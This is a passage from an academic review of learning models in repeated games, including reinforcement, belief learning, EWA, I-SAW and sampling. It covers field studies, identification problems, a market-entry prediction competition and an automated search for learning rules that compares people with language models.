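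Barrett and colleagues conclude that copying successful techniques was the main social influence, but the estimates leave considerable doubt about its size. The standard deviation for β was 0.84, which implies roughly a one in nine chance that the true value is zero or negative. We can also put the medians into the formula for S, leaving out the other cues, for a technique that opens a fruit in 42 seconds and an alternative that fails:

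| Share of observed attempts that used the successful technique | Chance of copying it | Chance of copying it if β were zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.70 |

On these figures, a preference for rare techniques did more than a preference for successful ones to help the canine seam technique begin to spread. The preference for rare techniques would also have kept it from taking over completely once it was common. Older monkeys were usually better at opening fruit, so copying them could look like copying success. The estimated effect of age was positive but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

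In *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning*, Canteloup, Cera and colleagues (2021) later gave a new food to two groups of wild vervet monkeys and found that payoff again influenced whom the animals copied. Rank did too, although it had no clear effect among the capuchins.

### Shoppers and firms

Shopping records contain far more choices but do not show how satisfied people were with what they bought. Ho and Chong (2003), in *A parsimonious model of stockkeeping-unit choice*, applied a reinforcement-type model to 133,492 purchases in 16 product categories. A stockkeeping unit is a single version of a product, such as one size and flavour of yoghurt. The model needs no extra parameters when a shop adds versions, which is useful in categories with many similar items.

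Ho and Chong compared their model of product choice with two leading ones. Theirs fitted the data used for estimation 7 per cent better and predicted new data 8 per cent better, measured by the probability it gave to the product a shopper actually bought. An 8 per cent improvement would raise a probability from 0.25 to 0.27. Their model used half as many parameters as the others, so overfitting is unlikely to explain its better results.

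The model is therefore useful for forecasting purchases, but accurate forecasts are weak evidence that shoppers learn. Suppose half of all shoppers buy brand A 90 per cent of the time, the other half buy brand B 90 per cent of the time, and nobody's tastes change. Someone who has just bought A will buy it again with probability 0.82, although A accounts for only half of all purchases. A model that raises A's attraction after each purchase of A would predict these shoppers' choices well, even though none of them is learning.

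*Just Starting Out* (2018), by Ulrich Doraszelski, Gregory Lewis and Ariel Pakes, follows companies over six years in a new British market for frequency response, a service that keeps the electricity grid stable. Mohlin and colleagues cite it as a rare field study of strategic learning. Prices eventually settled at a level consistent with equilibrium. Before that, models in which firms learned from past data about their rivals and about demand predicted behaviour better than an equilibrium model did. These findings agree with the laboratory evidence that learning models are most useful before play settles, but they support belief learning more directly than reinforcement.

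Researchers who study firms have to estimate profits, and they rarely know which of a rival's decisions a manager noticed. Forgone payoffs are even harder to estimate, because they depend on how customers and rivals would have responded to a price the firm never charged. Errors in these payoffs can distort the estimate of δ, EWA's weight on forgone payoffs. If managers respond fully to the profits they believe they missed, but the researcher's figures for those profits are mostly noise, the estimate of δ will be too low.

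Neither the lottery study nor the capuchin study estimates δ. A capuchin's closest equivalent to a forgone payoff is another monkey's success, but a technique that works for an adult male may not work for a juvenile. The field evidence is therefore more informative about learning from the results of other people and animals than about the feature that distinguishes EWA from its rivals.

### Learning rules in simulated markets and traffic

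Many researchers use these rules without testing them, because a simulation needs some account of how its agents adapt. One example is the electricity-market simulation that led to the repair for zero payoffs. A more recent one is Sun and Li's traffic model, which groups similar travellers and gives each group one large language model. Every day the language model reads a description of the group's journeys and identifies the routes that turned out well. A fixed formula based on the law of effect then makes travellers more likely to choose those routes.

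Sun and Li tested the system on three road networks, and traffic came close to user equilibrium, in which no traveller could save time by changing route. When language models revised the route choices directly, traffic remained unstable. The formula therefore makes the simulation more dependable, partly because Sun and Li designed its steps to shrink over time.

User equilibrium is a theoretical benchmark, not a record of what drivers did, so none of this shows that commuters learn by the law of effect. Sun and Li come closer to a test in a simulation of crowded public transport, where the response to changing travel times resembles findings from experiments with people. But the language model determines which journeys count as good, so the resemblance may come from that evaluation and not from the learning rule. Testing this would require keeping the evaluation fixed, changing the rule,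 and comparing the results with real passengers' choices.

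## Whether data can tell the learning rules apart

Laboratory researchers know what people saw and earned, which field researchers often have to guess. But they cannot observe the attractions or beliefs behind a choice, so they have to infer the learning rule from a series of choices. Several economists have argued that the usual data sets are rarely large enough for this, or that the usual methods favour the wrong rule.

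### Recovering a known rule

To test whether econometric methods can identify learning rules, Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players who followed known rules and applied four methods to their choices. All four had difficulty identifying the rules. A method can mistakenly reject the rule that produced the data or accept one that did not. Shachat and Swarthout (2002), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, describe the rates of both mistakes as "exceedingly high". Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in their review *Learning and Equilibrium*, gave lack of space as their main reason for leaving out most attempts to fit learning models to experiments, and Salmon's finding as another.

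Learning rules that make similar predictions are hard to tell apart without many observations. Suppose one rule always gives action A a probability of 0.60 and another always gives it 0.55. If the first rule is correct, the second will still have the higher log likelihood about 30 per cent of the time after 100 choices, and about 6 per cent of the time after 1,000. Adjustable parameters make it harder to identify the right rule, because a researcher can tune the wrong one until its predictions are close to those of the right one.

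James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, used two bidding tasks to look for the cause of the problem. In the first, an auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In the second, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, a person bids for an object against a randomly drawn price and buys at that price if the bid is higher. They simulated EWA bidders for 50 rounds with different values of the forgone-payoff weight δ, the retention rate φ and the cumulation parameter κ. They kept the random draws the same and compared each bidder's final choice probabilities with those of a bidder for whom all three parameters were 1.

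The test could not distinguish this bidder from 76 of the 215 other combinations in the auction, or from 172 of them in the second task. There, a bidder who ignored forgone payoffs often ended up with much the same choice probabilities as one who gave them full weight. The test only detects differences in cumulative probability of about 0.1 or more, so a long series of bids might still separate some of these bidders.

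James and Reagle also found the reverse problem, in which bidders with identical parameters often developed very different choice probabilities when they faced different random draws. This is less of an obstacle because a researcher who recorded the draws can include them in the calculation.

Larger experiments would help. Xie (2019), in *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*, points out that Salmon assumed only 40 participants, while some recent experiments have had about 1,000. When Xie simulated 1,000 EWA players with δ = 0.5 for 50 rounds, the estimates of δ averaged 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Since such errors usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, 40 players would give a standard deviation of about 0.08. If the researcher also had to estimate how much players valued each payoff, the standard deviation would be about 0.17, and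 estimates of δ anywhere from 0.16 to 0.84 would be unsurprising. But Xie gave all the simulated players the same parameters and fitted the correct model to their choices, and neither condition is likely to hold for real people.

### Differences between players

Researchers often estimate a single set of parameters for everyone in an experiment. *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (Wilcox, 2006) showed that if players' parameters differ, using a single set can produce a severe bias in favour of reinforcement learning over belief learning. The bias arises because past choices are evidence of what kind of person is choosing, as they are with shoppers who are loyal to one brand.

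Suppose everyone is a belief learner and has seen the same choices by opponents, so they all agree that A pays 1 more than B on average. Half the players have a payoff sensitivity λ of 2.2 and choose A with probability 0.90. The other half have a λ of zero and choose A with probability 0.50. A researcher who doesn't know which players are which can still learn something from their last three choices:

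| Times the player chose A in the last three rounds | Chance that the player is one of the sensitive ones | Chance of choosing A next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A belief-learning model with one λ for everyone gives all these players the same probability of A, because it uses only their opponents' past choices, which were the same for all of them. That probability is 0.70 if the model matches the average. A reinforcement model gives a higher probability of A to players who have chosen A more often, because they have earned A's payoffs more often. The reinforcement model can therefore predict better, even though nobody in the example learns by reinforcement.

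The bias also affects models that combine the two kinds of learning. In EWA, lowering δ makes a player's own past choices matter more, so a pooled estimate of δ can be too low. Camerer and Ho's 1999 estimates of around 0.5 may therefore understate how much people considered forgone payoffs.

One remedy is to estimate how the parameters are distributed across players. Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000), in *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, had already proposed treating each player's parameters as random draws from such a distribution. In the example, a model with a single λ gives three As in a row a probability of 0.7³, or 0.34. A model that allows for the two groups averages 0.9³ and 0.5³, which gives 0.43. The second model can then explain why some people keep choosing A without the assumption that they learn only from earned payoffs.

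Wilcox found that random-parameter methods can greatly reduce the bias even when they assume the wrong distribution of parameters across players. Estimating each player's parameters separately also avoids pooling, but it requires many choices from each player.

This bias is less of a concern for Erev and Roth's 1998 predictions across experiments, because their models simulated play from the first round and so could not use a real person's earlier choices to predict that person's later ones.

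### Money and utility

Most researchers who estimate these models set a payoff's utility, the value a player places on it, equal to the amount of money. They therefore assume that a payoff of 4 is twice as good as a payoff of 2, and that a payoff of zero is neither good nor bad. Xie argues that both assumptions can distort estimates of the learning parameters.

The location of zero on the payoff scale matters in EWA unless δ = 1. Xie proves that in a more general model, the location also matters if players forget the past at different rates for chosen and unchosen actions.

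Xie instead estimates the utility of each payoff together with the learning parameters. The simulation with 1,000 players shows the effect. Each player could take a safe payoff of 4 or choose a risky action that paid 9 if the other player also chose it and 1 otherwise. Utility was the square root of the payoff, so payoffs of 1, 4 and 9 had utilities of 1, 2 and 3.

| Utilities the researcher uses for payoffs of 1, 4 and 9 | Average estimate of δ (true value 0.50) |
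|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (correct) | 0.50 |
| 1, 4 and 9 (money) | 0.39 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (correct differences, wrong zero) | 0.72 |
| Estimated from the choices | 0.50 |

Measuring people's attitudes to risk separately would not be enough, because the utilities in the third row imply the same risk preferences as the correct ones but lead to a larger error in δ than treating money as utility does.

Xie then analysed experiments in which 864 students in Bonn each played one of twelve two-action games for 200 rounds. The analysis included the 463 students whose choices responded to their opponents' previous choices. The estimated utility of earning nothing was below zero, and extra points added less utility at higher payoffs. These results were clearly inconsistent with the assumption that utility equals money.

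With estimated utilities, EWA gave a δ of 0.78. The more general model, with its two rates of forgetting, implied that an action kept about 92 per cent of its attraction after rounds in which the player chose it, but only 25 per cent after other rounds. Its estimates of δ were higher, at 2.6 for forgone payoffs below the earned one and 3.2 for those at least as high. Treating money as utility lowered them to 1.8 and 2.2.

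Attractions in this model add up old payoffs as well as the latest one, so a δ above 1 need not mean that people care more about what they missed than about what they earned. If an action is worth 1 in every round, its attraction grows to about 12, or 1/(1 − 0.916), if the player always chooses it, but to only 3.4 or 4.2, depending on which δ applies, if the player never does. People seem to have judged the action they were using by its long record and the alternative mainly by its latest result. Values of δ from models with different assumptions about forgetting are therefore not comparable.

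The general model also predicted best when Xie estimated it on one type of game and tested it on another. In the full data set, replacing money with estimated utility raised the typical probability the model gave to the students' actual choices only from about 0.602 to 0.608. Treating money as utility may therefore worsen forecasts only slightly while seriously distorting the parameter estimates. Xie's estimates also assume that all 463 students had the same parameters, so some of the apparent memory for chosen actions may come from lasting differences between students, as in Wilcox's argument.

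### Why average behaviour reveals so little

In *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, Hopkins (2002) gives a theoretical reason why the learning rules are hard to tell apart. On average, reinforcement learning with experimentation and stochastic fictitious play both follow altered versions of the replicator equation, which makes actions more likely when they earn more than the player's average payoff.

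The case of two actions shows the connection. Let p be the probability of choosing A, and let u_A and u_B be the average payoffs. In Roth and Erev's basic model, with a total propensity of S, p changes per round by an average of about

(1/S) × p(1 − p)(u_A − u_B)

Now take a belief learner who uses the logit rule and has observed N rounds. The rule implies that the difference between the two expected payoffs is (1/λ) × ln[p/(1 − p)]. Each new round moves this difference about 1/N of the way towards the difference between the current payoffs. On average, p therefore changes by about

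(λ/N) × p(1 − p) × {(u_A − u_B) − (1/λ) × ln[p/(1 − p)]}

The first part has the same form as in the reinforcement model. The logarithm pulls p back towards one half, and the pull is weaker when λ is high. In reinforcement learning, experimentation adds a similar pull by giving some of each payoff to the action the player did not choose.

The factors at the front, 1/S and λ/N, set the speed of learning. If the average payoff is 1, S and N both eventually grow by about 1 per round, so a belief learner with λ = 5 learns roughly five times as fast as a reinforcement learner. Hopkins concludes that the main identifiable difference between the two rules is that stochastic fictitious play is faster. In many games they have the same long-run behaviour. If play that starts near a mixed equilibrium returns to it under stochastic fictitious play, it also returns under reinforcement learning with experimentation.

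Data on where play ends up therefore often can't separate the rules. Early rounds are more informative, but researchers usually estimate the parameters that control speed, such as S(1) and λ, from the same data, so a slow belief learner can look much like a fast reinforcement learner. For the same reason, Erev and Roth's success in 1998 at predicting average choices across experiments is evidence that people learn, but much weaker evidence that they ignore forgone payoffs.

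Hopkins's result concerns average movements, so the rules can still differ after a single round, as they do after a loss in the Delhi constant-sum games. Researchers can detect this difference only by tracking individual choices and the forgone payoffs that preceded them.

### People against learning algorithms

In an ordinary game, both players' choices depend on a shared history, which makes it hard to work out how either of them learns. In the later version of their paper, Shachat and Swarthout (2008) avoided this problem by having people play against computers that followed either the Erev–Roth rule or EWA.

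The experiment used two games with two actions each. In Pursue-Evade, one player wins 1 from the other if both choose Left, 2 if both choose Right, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses Left two-thirds of the time. In Gamble-Safe, each player can take a safe payoff of 1 or gamble for 2 or nothing. One player's gamble succeeds if the opponent also gambles, and the other's succeeds if the opponent plays safe.

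Shachat and Swarthout first estimated the parameters from games between people. In the main experiment, two new participants played each other for 23 rounds, then a computer secretly replaced each person's opponent. The algorithms had been updating their numbers since the first round, so they already had a history of the game when they took over. To hide the change, the computers revealed their choices only after both people had chosen.

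Gamble-Safe had no EWA opponent. In two of the original pairs, one player had settled on the safe action while the other kept gambling. EWA gave those safe choices a probability close to zero, so its parameters could not be estimated by maximum likelihood.

The table shows the correlation between each algorithm's choice frequencies and those of its human opponents, along with the algorithm's earnings per round. In each game, the matcher gains when both players choose the same action, and the mismatcher gains when they choose different ones. An algorithm that responds well should therefore have a positive correlation as matcher and a negative one as mismatcher.

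| Algorithm, game and role | Correlation with opponents' choices | Algorithm's average earnings | People's average earnings in the same role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erev–Roth, Gamble-Safe, matcher | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Erev–Roth, Gamble-Safe, mismatcher | −0.98 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Erev–Roth, Pursue-Evade, matcher | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Erev–Roth, Pursue-Evade, mismatcher | −0.34 | −0.68 | −0.67 |
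| EWA, Pursue-Evade, matcher | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| EWA, Pursue-Evade, mismatcher | −0.31 | −0.72 | −0.67 |

All six correlations have the right sign, and four are statistically significant. But none of the algorithms earned significantly more than people did in the same role, and the first and last algorithms in the table earned significantly less.

The algorithms responded to opportunities, but too weakly to profit from them. One participant in Gamble-Safe always played safe, so the computer could have won 2 in every round by gambling, but it gambled only about 70 per cent of the time. In Pursue-Evade, if the matcher chooses Left 60 per cent of the time, the mismatcher should always choose Left. An algorithm that moves only from 50 to 55 per cent Left loses an average of 0.69 per round, more than the 0.67 it would lose by playing the equilibrium mixture.

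People playing each other showed no significant correlation between the two players' choices. Earlier experiments against computers with fixed strategies suggest that people are less sensitive than the algorithms to small departures from equilibrium but respond more strongly to large ones. In the Pursue-Evade game, Shachat and Swarthout found that people began to exploit a computer only when its mixture was more than 15 percentage points from equilibrium. Many then switched entirely to the best response. A plot of their responses would look more like a step than the algorithms' nearly straight line.

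Simulations alone would not have shown this difference. When two copies of an algorithm played each other, both stayed close to their average choice frequencies, so neither had much to respond to. The simulated choices matched people's average choices fairly well but varied less, which made the algorithms look unresponsive. The algorithms' sensitivity became visible only against human opponents, whose choices varied more.

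Each row of the table rests on only about 12 to 15 human–computer pairs. The algorithms used parameters fitted to groups, so averaging over people who respond differently may explain some of their caution. The results give strong reason to doubt that either fitted rule describes individuals well, but they do not show which is closer to the truth.

### Designs that separate the rules

One way to tell the learning rules apart is to vary what players can see, because belief-learning models do not apply when players know only their own actions and payoffs (Chen and Khoroshilov, 2003).

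Duffy and Hopkins did this with a game in which six people repeatedly chose between X and Y. Y always paid 8, while X paid 8.20 if two people chose it but only 6.20 if three did. Both reinforcement learning and fictitious play predict that eventually two people in each group will always choose X and the other four will always choose Y. In some groups, people saw only their own payoffs. In others, they also learned how many people had chosen each action, and in the rest they saw every person's choice.

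Reinforcement learning predicts the same behaviour in all three conditions because it uses only earned payoffs. A rule that uses forgone payoffs predicts a change once people know the numbers, but no further change when they see who chose what. Hopkins (2008), in *Modelling How People Learn in Games*, reports that groups sorted themselves only when they could see each person's choices, which neither rule predicts. People may have noticed that the same two players kept choosing X and decided to leave it to them.

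In this experiment, people who saw only their own payoffs began to approach equilibrium only after nearly 100 rounds, so a 50-round experiment would have missed this change. More rounds per person also make it easier to estimate individual parameters, as long as people keep using the same rule. Salmon, in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, collected new kinds of data to overcome the weakness of the usual tests and found support for the idea that people change their decision rules over time. If they do, one set of parameters for a long session may describe a mixture of rules.

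Experimenters can also choose games for which the theories make different predictions. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins added a fourth action, Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors and used two versions of the game. In the equilibrium of both, players choose Dumb half the time. In the first version, a win pays 120, a loss pays nothing, and players who tie by choosing the same one of the original three actions get 90 each. In the second, a win pays 150 and a tie 60. Learning models predict that in the first version players will stop choosing Dumb and cycle through rock, paper and scissors, while in the second their play will approach the equilibrium.

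Players chose Dumb less often in the first version, which equilibrium cannot explain. But they did not abandon it, and play in both versions tended to move towards equilibrium over 80 rounds. The game is a good test of learning against equilibrium but not of one learning rule against another, because reinforcement learning and fictitious play both predict that the first version is unstable.

A task can separate those rules only if success with one action can be a reason to choose another. For instance, winning with one box could be evidence that a second box is even more likely to win. Reinforcement then favours repeating the choice, while Bayesian updating, which revises beliefs according to the laws of probability, favours switching. *Part-Time Bayesians* studies a task where the two can conflict, using statistical models that allow the rule to differ between people and to change within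 one person. It finds that most people relied on both rules.

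## Rival accounts: small samples of experience, and rules found by automated search

The learning rules compared so far all reduce a person's history to one gradually changing number per action. EWA also keeps an experience weight, and fictitious play can be written in the same form, as shown earlier. Once a model has updated its numbers, it doesn't use the individual rounds again. An action that paid 1 in each of ten rounds has the same plain average as one that paid 10 once and nothing nine times, so a player who stores only averages treats the two alike.

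People probably remember more than an average of their past payoffs. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, imagine a task with two keys. Bottom always pays 0, while Top pays 4 in every fifth round and −1 in all the others. By round 100, most people would presumably have noticed the pattern and would choose Top. But Top pays nothing on average and has just lost four times in a row, so an adjustment model with parameter values from an earlier experiment predicts that they would choose it only 15 per cent of the time. Most laboratory games have no such pattern, but the thought experiment shows that a person who stored only an average would miss one.

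Behaviour does not always change gradually either. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public-goods games, where giving to a shared project helps the group but costs the giver. They classed 21.4 per cent of them as "Switchers", who often switched between cooperating and holding back. This is weaker evidence than the thought experiment, because an adjustment model whose choice probabilities stay near one half will also produce frequent switching.

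### Choosing from a small sample

In sampling models, people remember many past rounds but consult only a few of them for each choice. They average what each action paid in those rounds and choose the action with the highest average.

Suppose a safe option always pays 0.6, and a risky one pays 1.5 in 94 per cent of rounds and loses 20 in the rest. The risky option averages 0.94 × 1.5 − 0.06 × 20 = 0.21, so the safe one is better. But if a person recalls only rounds without a loss, the risky option seems to be worth 1.5. A single loss among as many as 23 recalled rounds is enough to make it look worse than the safe option. For samples of that size or smaller, the chance of choosing the risky option is therefore 0.94 raised to the number of rounds recalled:

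| Rounds recalled | Chance of choosing the risky option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 20 | 29% |

Someone who recalls ten rounds will make the worse choice more than half the time, even after thousands of rounds. The same reasoning predicts that people will pass up an option whose rare outcome is a large gain.

### A competition to predict market entry

In *A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games* (2010), Erev, Ert and Roth invited other researchers to predict how people would behave in games that nobody had yet played in a laboratory. The three had concluded that Erev and Roth's 1998 study covered too few games (twelve) and too few families of models (two). In an earlier competition on individual decisions, models in which people recall particular experiences had predicted better than models in which people adjust propensities.

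In each game, four people separately decide whether to enter a risky market. An entrant earns

10 − kE + G

where E is the number of entrants, k lies between 2 and 7, and G is the result of a gamble that averages about zero. Someone who stays out wins or loses a fraction of G, with equal probability. When k is 2, everyone should enter. When k is 7, a lone entrant earns 3 on average but two entrants lose 4 each, so one equilibrium has a single entrant.

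Erev, Ert and Roth drew 40 games at random, and 120 students at Harvard each played ten of them for 50 rounds. The students did not know the payoff formula, but after each round they saw their payoff and what the other choice would have paid.

Two of these games show how little rare outcomes mattered. In both, k was 6 and the equilibrium entry rate was about a quarter. In one game, the gamble usually lost 10 but paid 90 one time in ten, and the entry rate over the last 25 rounds was 27 per cent. In the other, the gamble usually paid 20 but lost 90 almost one time in five, and the entry rate over the same rounds was 55 per cent.

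The students also seemed to draw on old rounds. They chose the option that had done best in the latest round 67.4 per cent of the time, and the option that had done best one round earlier 65.4 per cent of the time. For older rounds, up to twelve back, the figure stayed between 65.1 and 66.0 per cent, whereas it should have kept falling if memories faded steadily. But this does not prove that the students remembered those rounds, because an option that does best in most rounds will match people's usual choice whether or not they remember any particular round.

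Contestants received these data and submitted computer programs to predict 40 new games drawn in the same way. The programs had to predict how often people would enter, how much they would earn and how often they would switch, in both the first and last 25 rounds. The score divides each squared error by the error expected from the limited number of players. A model that predicted the true average in every game would score about 1, and higher scores are worse.

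### How I-SAW chooses

The best model the organisers supplied as a benchmark was I-SAW, short for inertia, sampling and weighting. In each round, a simulated player goes through up to four steps:

1. **Explore.** With a small probability, the player ignores experience and enters with probability 0.66, the rate at which people entered in the first round. Everyone does this in round 1.
2. **Repeat.** A player who does not explore may simply repeat the last choice. The probability is r^surprise, where r is a personal constant below 1 and surprise lies between 0 and 1.
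3. **Sample.** A player who does neither recalls one, two or three past rounds. Each draw has some extra chance of being the latest round, and otherwise all past rounds are equally likely.
4. **Weigh.** The player values each option at (1 − w) × its average in the sample + w × its average over all past rounds, and chooses the option with the higher value.

To calculate surprise, the model compares each option's latest payoff with its payoff one round earlier and with its average so far. The average of these differences is the gap, and surprise is gap/(usual gap + gap). With r = 0.2, a player who does not explore is certain to repeat the last choice if the gap is zero. The chance of repeating in step 2 falls to 45 per cent after a gap of the usual size, and to 30 per cent after a gap three times that size.

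To illustrate steps 3 and 4, suppose entering would have paid 2 in nine of the past ten rounds and lost 28 in the other, for an average of −1, while staying out always paid 0. A player with w = 0.2 who recalls one of the nine good rounds values entry at 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4, and enters. A player with w = 0.8 who recalls the same round values entry at −0.4 and stays out. In this example, players with w above two thirds always stay out, and the others enter whenever their sample misses the loss.

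In I-SAW, a surprise makes the player reconsider, and even an unexpectedly good payoff can lead to a switch. Erev, Ert and Roth added this effect because people switched most often when the gamble's two results were about equally likely. Surprise works differently in self-tuning EWA, where an unexpected move by the opponent reduces the weight of old payoffs.

### The scores

The table gives each model's fit to the first 40 games, as first published. Erev, Ert and Roth issued a correction in July 2010, after Ion Juvina found an error in the paper. The first two columns cover the last 25 rounds, and the third averages all six measures. The normalised models are less sensitive to payoffs when payoffs vary a lot.

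| Model | Entry rate | Switching | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without randomising | 21.6 | 39.9 | 36.7 |
| Equilibrium with identical players | 24.3 | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.6 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 5.2 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Experience-weighted attraction | 8.0 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, normalised | 10.3 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Fictitious play, normalised | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
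| Sampling and weighting, without inertia | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| I-SAW | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

EWA, with an estimated δ of 0.5, fitted better than the plain versions of reinforcement learning and fictitious play, the two models it combines, but worse than the normalised versions of both. Of I-SAW's components, sampling made the biggest difference to the entry rates, and inertia made the biggest difference to switching. However, Erev, Ert and Roth had designed I-SAW to reproduce eight regularities they found in these data and in earlier studies, so its good fit is unsurprising.

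The new games were a fairer test, and I-SAW scored 1.17 on them. The winning entry, from a team at National Taiwan University, scored 1.02, close to the best score that could be expected. *Bounded Memory, Inertia, Sampling and Weighting Model for Market Entry Games* describes the team's one change to I-SAW, which was that players sample only from the last six rounds. The overall average still covers every round, so players keep a general impression of the distant past but no details. When the team estimated the model on the second set of games and predicted the first, the model again predicted better than I-SAW.

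### Sampling against adjustment

A serious objection is that the competition scored averages across players. Individuals might each adjust gradually, at different speeds, and still produce averages that resemble sampling. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi tested this with data from an experiment in which 246 online workers chose repeatedly among three keys. The workers completed two or three tasks of 100 rounds each and saw what all three keys paid in every round.

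The tasks differed in a "tax" on the moderately risky key. These were the payoffs for one group:

| Key | Usual payoff | Chance of losing 20 instead | Average with a tax of 0.4 | Average with a tax of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Moderate risk | 2 − tax | 3% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| High risk | 1.5 | 6% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The higher tax makes the safe key the best on average, but it lowers the moderate key's usual payoff from 1.6 to 1.2, below the high-risk key's 1.5. Most people in this group preferred the high-risk key to the safe one. Their accident rate, the expected share of choices that lead to a loss of 20, rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent.

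Small samples explain this result, but so does a very short memory, because someone who considers only the latest round will also miss most rare losses. Spektor and Wulff had made this argument in 2021 with an adjustment model, in which the value of each key moves a fraction α of the way towards its latest payoff. The player picks the key with the highest value, except for occasional random choices. In EWA's terms, the model averages payoffs, gives forgone payoffs full weight and has a retention rate of 1 − α. About 32 per cent of participants had an estimated α of 0.85 or more, which means they responded almost entirely to the latest round.

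Erev, Cohen and Yakobi changed only how this model values the keys, using the average payoff from a random sample of past rounds instead. They then predicted each person's choices at one tax level from that person's choices at the others. The sampling model predicted better for 157 of the 246 people. It typically gave the actual choice a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.36 for the adjustment model and 0.33 for guessing at random.

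People's reactions to the latest round help explain the difference. If a third of them considered only that round, they should have moved quickly to whichever key had just paid best. In the two groups that Erev, Cohen and Yakobi examined more closely, people were typically 16 percentage points more likely to choose a key after it had given the best payoff than after it had not. The sampling model predicted 16 points, and the adjustment model predicted 41. A person who relies on a small sample of past rounds can overlook a rare loss without being especially sensitive to the latest result.

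The adjustment model also needed very different parameters for similar tasks. When Erev, Cohen and Yakobi fitted one set of values to each of the three groups, the best values of α were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.99, while the best sample sizes were 20, 20 and 10. Sarin and Vahid's adjustment rule likewise needed very different parameters across Erev and Roth's twelve games.

Neither model included any tendency to repeat the last choice, and both predicted too little repetition. People in those two groups repeated their last choice about 80 per cent of the time, while the adjustment model predicted 53 to 66 per cent and the sampling model 58 to 71 per cent. This omission hurts the adjustment model more. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi simulated players who chose a risky option 30 per cent of the time and usually repeated their last choice. When they fitted each model to players who otherwise followed its own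 rule, the adjustment model put the rate of risky choices at 48 per cent and the sampling model put it at 37 per cent. Part of the sampling model's advantage may therefore disappear if both models include a bias towards repetition. Adding such a bias greatly improved reinforcement models in the recent bandit experiment.

### Why Erev still sees a use for adjustment models

Erev helped create the propensity model, but by 2022 he and his colleagues thought sampling models usually predict better. They proposed to settle the dispute by comparing predictions, and did not claim that people literally draw past rounds at random. The sampling model also does badly in their own thought experiment, where it gives Top only a 29 per cent chance of being chosen in round 100.

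They suggest that people look for past rounds that resemble the present one. In the thought experiment, the most similar rounds are those that followed four losses in a row, and in those rounds Top paid 4. When people cannot tell which rounds are similar, the ones they recall have little connection with what happens next, so their choices look much as if they had sampled past rounds at random. This process would explain both results, but the explanation needs a theory of what people find similar, which Erev, Cohen and Yakobi say is still incomplete.

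They also set out the case for adjustment models. A player needs to remember only one value per option, and in a stable setting this can lead to nearly optimal choices. The calculations correlate with well-documented brain activity, and the estimated parameters capture differences between people. Simple versions also predict average behaviour well, as Erev and Roth's three-parameter model did in 1998. Even in the tax experiment, the adjustment model's typical error in predicting accident rates was only about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for sampling. Someone forecasting the average effect of a tax would lose little accuracy by using the simpler account of memory.

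### Letting a computer search for the rule

Researchers usually invent a learning rule and then test it. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) instead searched for rules using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short computer programs. The search favoured programs that predicted choices well and were simple enough for a person to understand.

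The human data came from 411 people who made 129,087 choices in rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted up to 300 rounds and was against one of 15 computer opponents. Seven of the opponents followed a fixed rule 90 per cent of the time, such as playing the move that beats the person's last move. The other eight looked for patterns in the person's play and tried to exploit them.

On games that the search had not used, the best program predicted people's choices significantly better than a version of EWA did, and about as well as a neural network. Wang and colleagues gave this unusual version of EWA some ability to anticipate an opponent's learning, and separate attractions for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds. Even a full game provides fewer than four rounds per history on average, which may have been too few for the model to learn much. The result does not show how well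 ordinary EWA would have done.

To see what the search had found, Wang and colleagues examined the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best. It contains the following elements:

- a value for each move, which depends on the person's previous move and on how often the opponent has recently played each move
- different learning speeds for results that are better and worse than expected
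- estimated values for a win, a tie and a loss, instead of the points actually awarded
- a tendency to repeat the last move
- more random choices after a surprising result.

The program learns from obtained payoffs and the opponent's moves, but it does not update the values of moves the person did not choose. It therefore combines reinforcement with beliefs differently from EWA, which uses forgone payoffs.

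Much of this list is familiar. Repetition and surprise are also central to I-SAW, and Xie found that estimating the value of payoffs improves learning models. But the language model that wrote the programs had probably learned about such theories from its training data, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than an independent discovery would be. Wang and colleagues also fitted one set of parameters to everybody, because most people had played only one game. Wilcox showed that when a model is fitted this way, lasting differences between people can look like an effect of their own past choices, including a tendency to repeat them.

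The study's main purpose was to compare people with language models. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. The programs that described the two models tracked how an opponent's next move depended on earlier ones, while the program that described people tracked only how often the opponent played each move.

### Reasoning about the opponent

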